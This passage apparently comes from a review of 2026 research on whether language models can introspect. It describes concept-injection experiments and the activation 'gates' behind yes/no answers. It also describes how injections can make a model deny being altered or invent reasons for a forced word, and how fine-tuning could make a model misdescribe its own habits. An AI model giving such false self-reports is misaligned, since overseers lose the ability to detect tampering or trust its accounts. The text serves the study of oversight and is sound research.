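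Smaller models do worse on this control. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asks small open models questions such as "Is the Moon made of green cheese?" and finds that injection makes them more likely to answer yes in general, with stronger injections having a larger effect. A yes from one of these models is therefore weak evidence that it detected anything.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Averaged over injection strengths, the detection rate at the best layer was 54% for Qwen and 32% for Llama, with no false alarms in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. These rates exclude incoherent answers and count detections even when the model didn't name the right concept, so they aren't directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%.

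Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of a general tendency to say yes, but they also tried questions that resembled the real one more closely and whose correct answer was no. At the layer where Qwen detected the most injections, a strong injection made it agree in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to either of these. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so the detection rates there mostly reflect the style of the question.

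A better test has the model locate the alteration instead of answering yes or no. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a text with ten marked tokens and either altered the activations at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". A tendency to say yes doesn't help it choose among ten positions, and guessing among them would be right 10% of the time.

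| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the positions, and the results varied greatly with the labels. When the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in random order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection. Zou and colleagues used the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the rates for ordinary concepts are probably lower. But the experiment shows that some information about where an alteration was made reaches the answer, which a general tendency to say yes can't explain.

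### Noticing an alteration without identifying it

In Lederman and Mahowald's trials, Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those answers were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected.

A model may correctly name a concept injected into its processing without having detected it, because adding a vector that represents bread to the model's activations makes it more likely to say "bread" about anything. Lederman and Mahowald tested this on Qwen by stopping the injection just before the answer began. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at most of the later layers. Its right guesses also came later in the answer than its wrong ones. This suggests that Qwen first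 detects that something is unusual and then arrives at a word.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, examine what the models register as unusual. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false alarms in ordinary trials. The researchers also ran trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the text that it was obsessed with some concept. Both models often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers added "textual manipulation" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

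Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularity in general, which doesn't require them to represent their own states. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change still counts as introspection if the report depends on the change in the right way. For a self-test, whether this counts as introspection matters less than the models' confusion of injections with odd instructions. An odd instruction from a user is an ordinary input that a correctly working model should process, whereas an injection means that the machine isn't carrying out the calculation its weights specify. An answer that doesn't distinguish between them doesn't show whether anything needs repair.

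The models may also confuse a change in the activations with a change in the weights. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking the model about the injection, so it could rely only on stored results from the earlier text. In some trials they wrongly told the model that researchers had retrained its weights. It did about as well as when they described the change correctly, so it would apparently have confirmed either account.

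### Evidence that the answer leaves out

At first, an injection raised the probability that the model in this experiment would say yes only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier activations, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

The document didn't help every model. It reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. A poetic text had a similar effect on the Qwen model, making it less likely to say yes after an injection than without one. An observer who had measured both probabilities could still use such answers as evidence, by counting a "no" in favor of an injection and a "yes" against it.

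Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, which calculates what the model would answer if it stopped at an earlier layer. After an injection, the probability of a yes came close to 100% near layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their models had answered no. Someone examining the activations from outside can therefore detect injections even when the model answers no.

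*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) traces part of the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. Certain features in the model's later layers, which the paper calls gates, promote the answer "no". An injection activates many features in earlier layers, each of which responds to particular kinds of change, and together these suppress the gates. If the gates are suppressed enough, the model answers "yes". Because "no" is the default, it can mean either that nothing was injected or that the injection didn't suppress the gates enough.

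Zou and colleagues criticise this study for relying on a separately trained approximation of the network. They instead examined attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and found small groups that control whether a model reports an alteration. Macar and colleagues, however, had found that disabling whole layers of attention made little difference. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models and model sizes, so the general mechanism is still uncertain.

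### What training changes

Models that have only learned to predict text don't seem able to tell whether their processing was altered. Lindsey found that such models give many false alarms and perform no better than chance. Macar and colleagues compared three versions of Gemma 3 27B.

| Version | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to predict text | about 40% | 42% |
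| Released chat model | 11% | 0% |
| Chat model with its tendency to refuse requests removed | 64% | 7% |

The first version answers yes in about 40% of trials whether or not there was an injection, so that rate is not evidence that it can detect injections. The chat model detects far fewer injections at this strength, but its answers do depend on whether there was one. Another model, OLMo, gained this ability when its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they trained it on good answers alone.

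Training a model specifically for the task helps much more, so the low detection rates in the earlier experiments are not a fixed limit. Macar and colleagues added a single fixed vector to Gemma's activations and adjusted it until the model answered correctly for 400 concepts. On 100 new concepts, the detection rate rose by 75 percentage points, still without false alarms. They also report that Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa reached 95.5% accuracy by retraining a small number of weights.

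But Gemma's extra vector is itself always added to the activations. In trials without a further injection, the model outputs that it detects nothing, as the researchers trained it to. A report of "nothing unusual" is therefore relative to whatever the training treated as normal, which may itself be an alteration.

### Describing a trained habit and naming a version

Developers can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which is further training that alters its weights. Lindsey describes experiments in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues gave two OpenAI models random preferences, such as how much each feature of an option should count in a decision. The models could then report these preferences fairly accurately without seeing any of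 their own choices.

These results are better evidence of self-description than a general statement about neural networks, because the models could not have copied random preferences from the internet. But Singh and colleagues point out that the models may be recalling facts about themselves stored during fine-tuning, rather than monitoring their decisions as they make them. Stored facts can go out of date if someone changes the weights again.

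Felix Binder and colleagues found that fine-tuned models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. Siyuan Song and colleagues argue that this kind of result arises because a model predicts similar models well, and no model is more similar to it than itself. On that view, the model has no special access to its own workings, and a close copy could predict its behaviour equally well.

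A model's accurate description of its behaviour does not show whether that behaviour was intended. A model may correctly report "I take risks" when its developers wanted it to be cautious. Such a report is useful to the developers, who can compare it with their plans, but fine-tuning could also teach a model to take risks and call itself cautious.

The name or version number a model gives is even less informative. If developers train version 2 to give its number, then adjust the weights to make version 3 without updating those training examples, the new model may still give its number as 2. It may also repeat a name from its instructions. Some researchers have tested whether models can recognise text they wrote. According to Lindsey, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found some ability to do this, while Tim Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found no consistent sign of it. Even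 perfect recognition of a writing style wouldn't show that every weight is what the developers intended.

### Alterations that reach the answer

All the detection rates come from alterations that researchers chose, usually concept vectors added at one layer or a few. Like detection rates for planted hardware faults, these rates are weak evidence of how well models detect other kinds of alteration. In particular, they don't cover an alteration that also changes the part of the network that produces the report.

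After injecting a concept into Gemma, Macar and colleagues reset the model's gates to the values they would have had without the injection. The detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. But when they started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected something, it still named the right concept in 46% of trials, compared with 58% without the reset. Much of the injected information was therefore still in the model, even though its answers mostly denied that anything had happened. Zou and colleagues also suppressed reports by resetting a few attention heads.

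An alteration can produce a false account as well as a false denial. Lindsey forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the activation pattern for "bread" before the forced word, the model often claimed that the word was intentional and invented a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" after the forced word, did not have the same effect. The model appears to use its earlier activations to check whether it intended a word, so altering those activations can make the check give the wrong answer.

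Instead of relying on the model's answer, engineers can compare its activations with those of an untouched copy, much as researchers compared defective training machines with healthy ones. If both copies do the arithmetic in the same order, the comparison reveals even a small injection, including one that makes the model answer "no" when asked whether it was altered. But whoever made the alteration must not have access to the untouched copy, and the comparison would miss a mistake made in training because both copies would have it.
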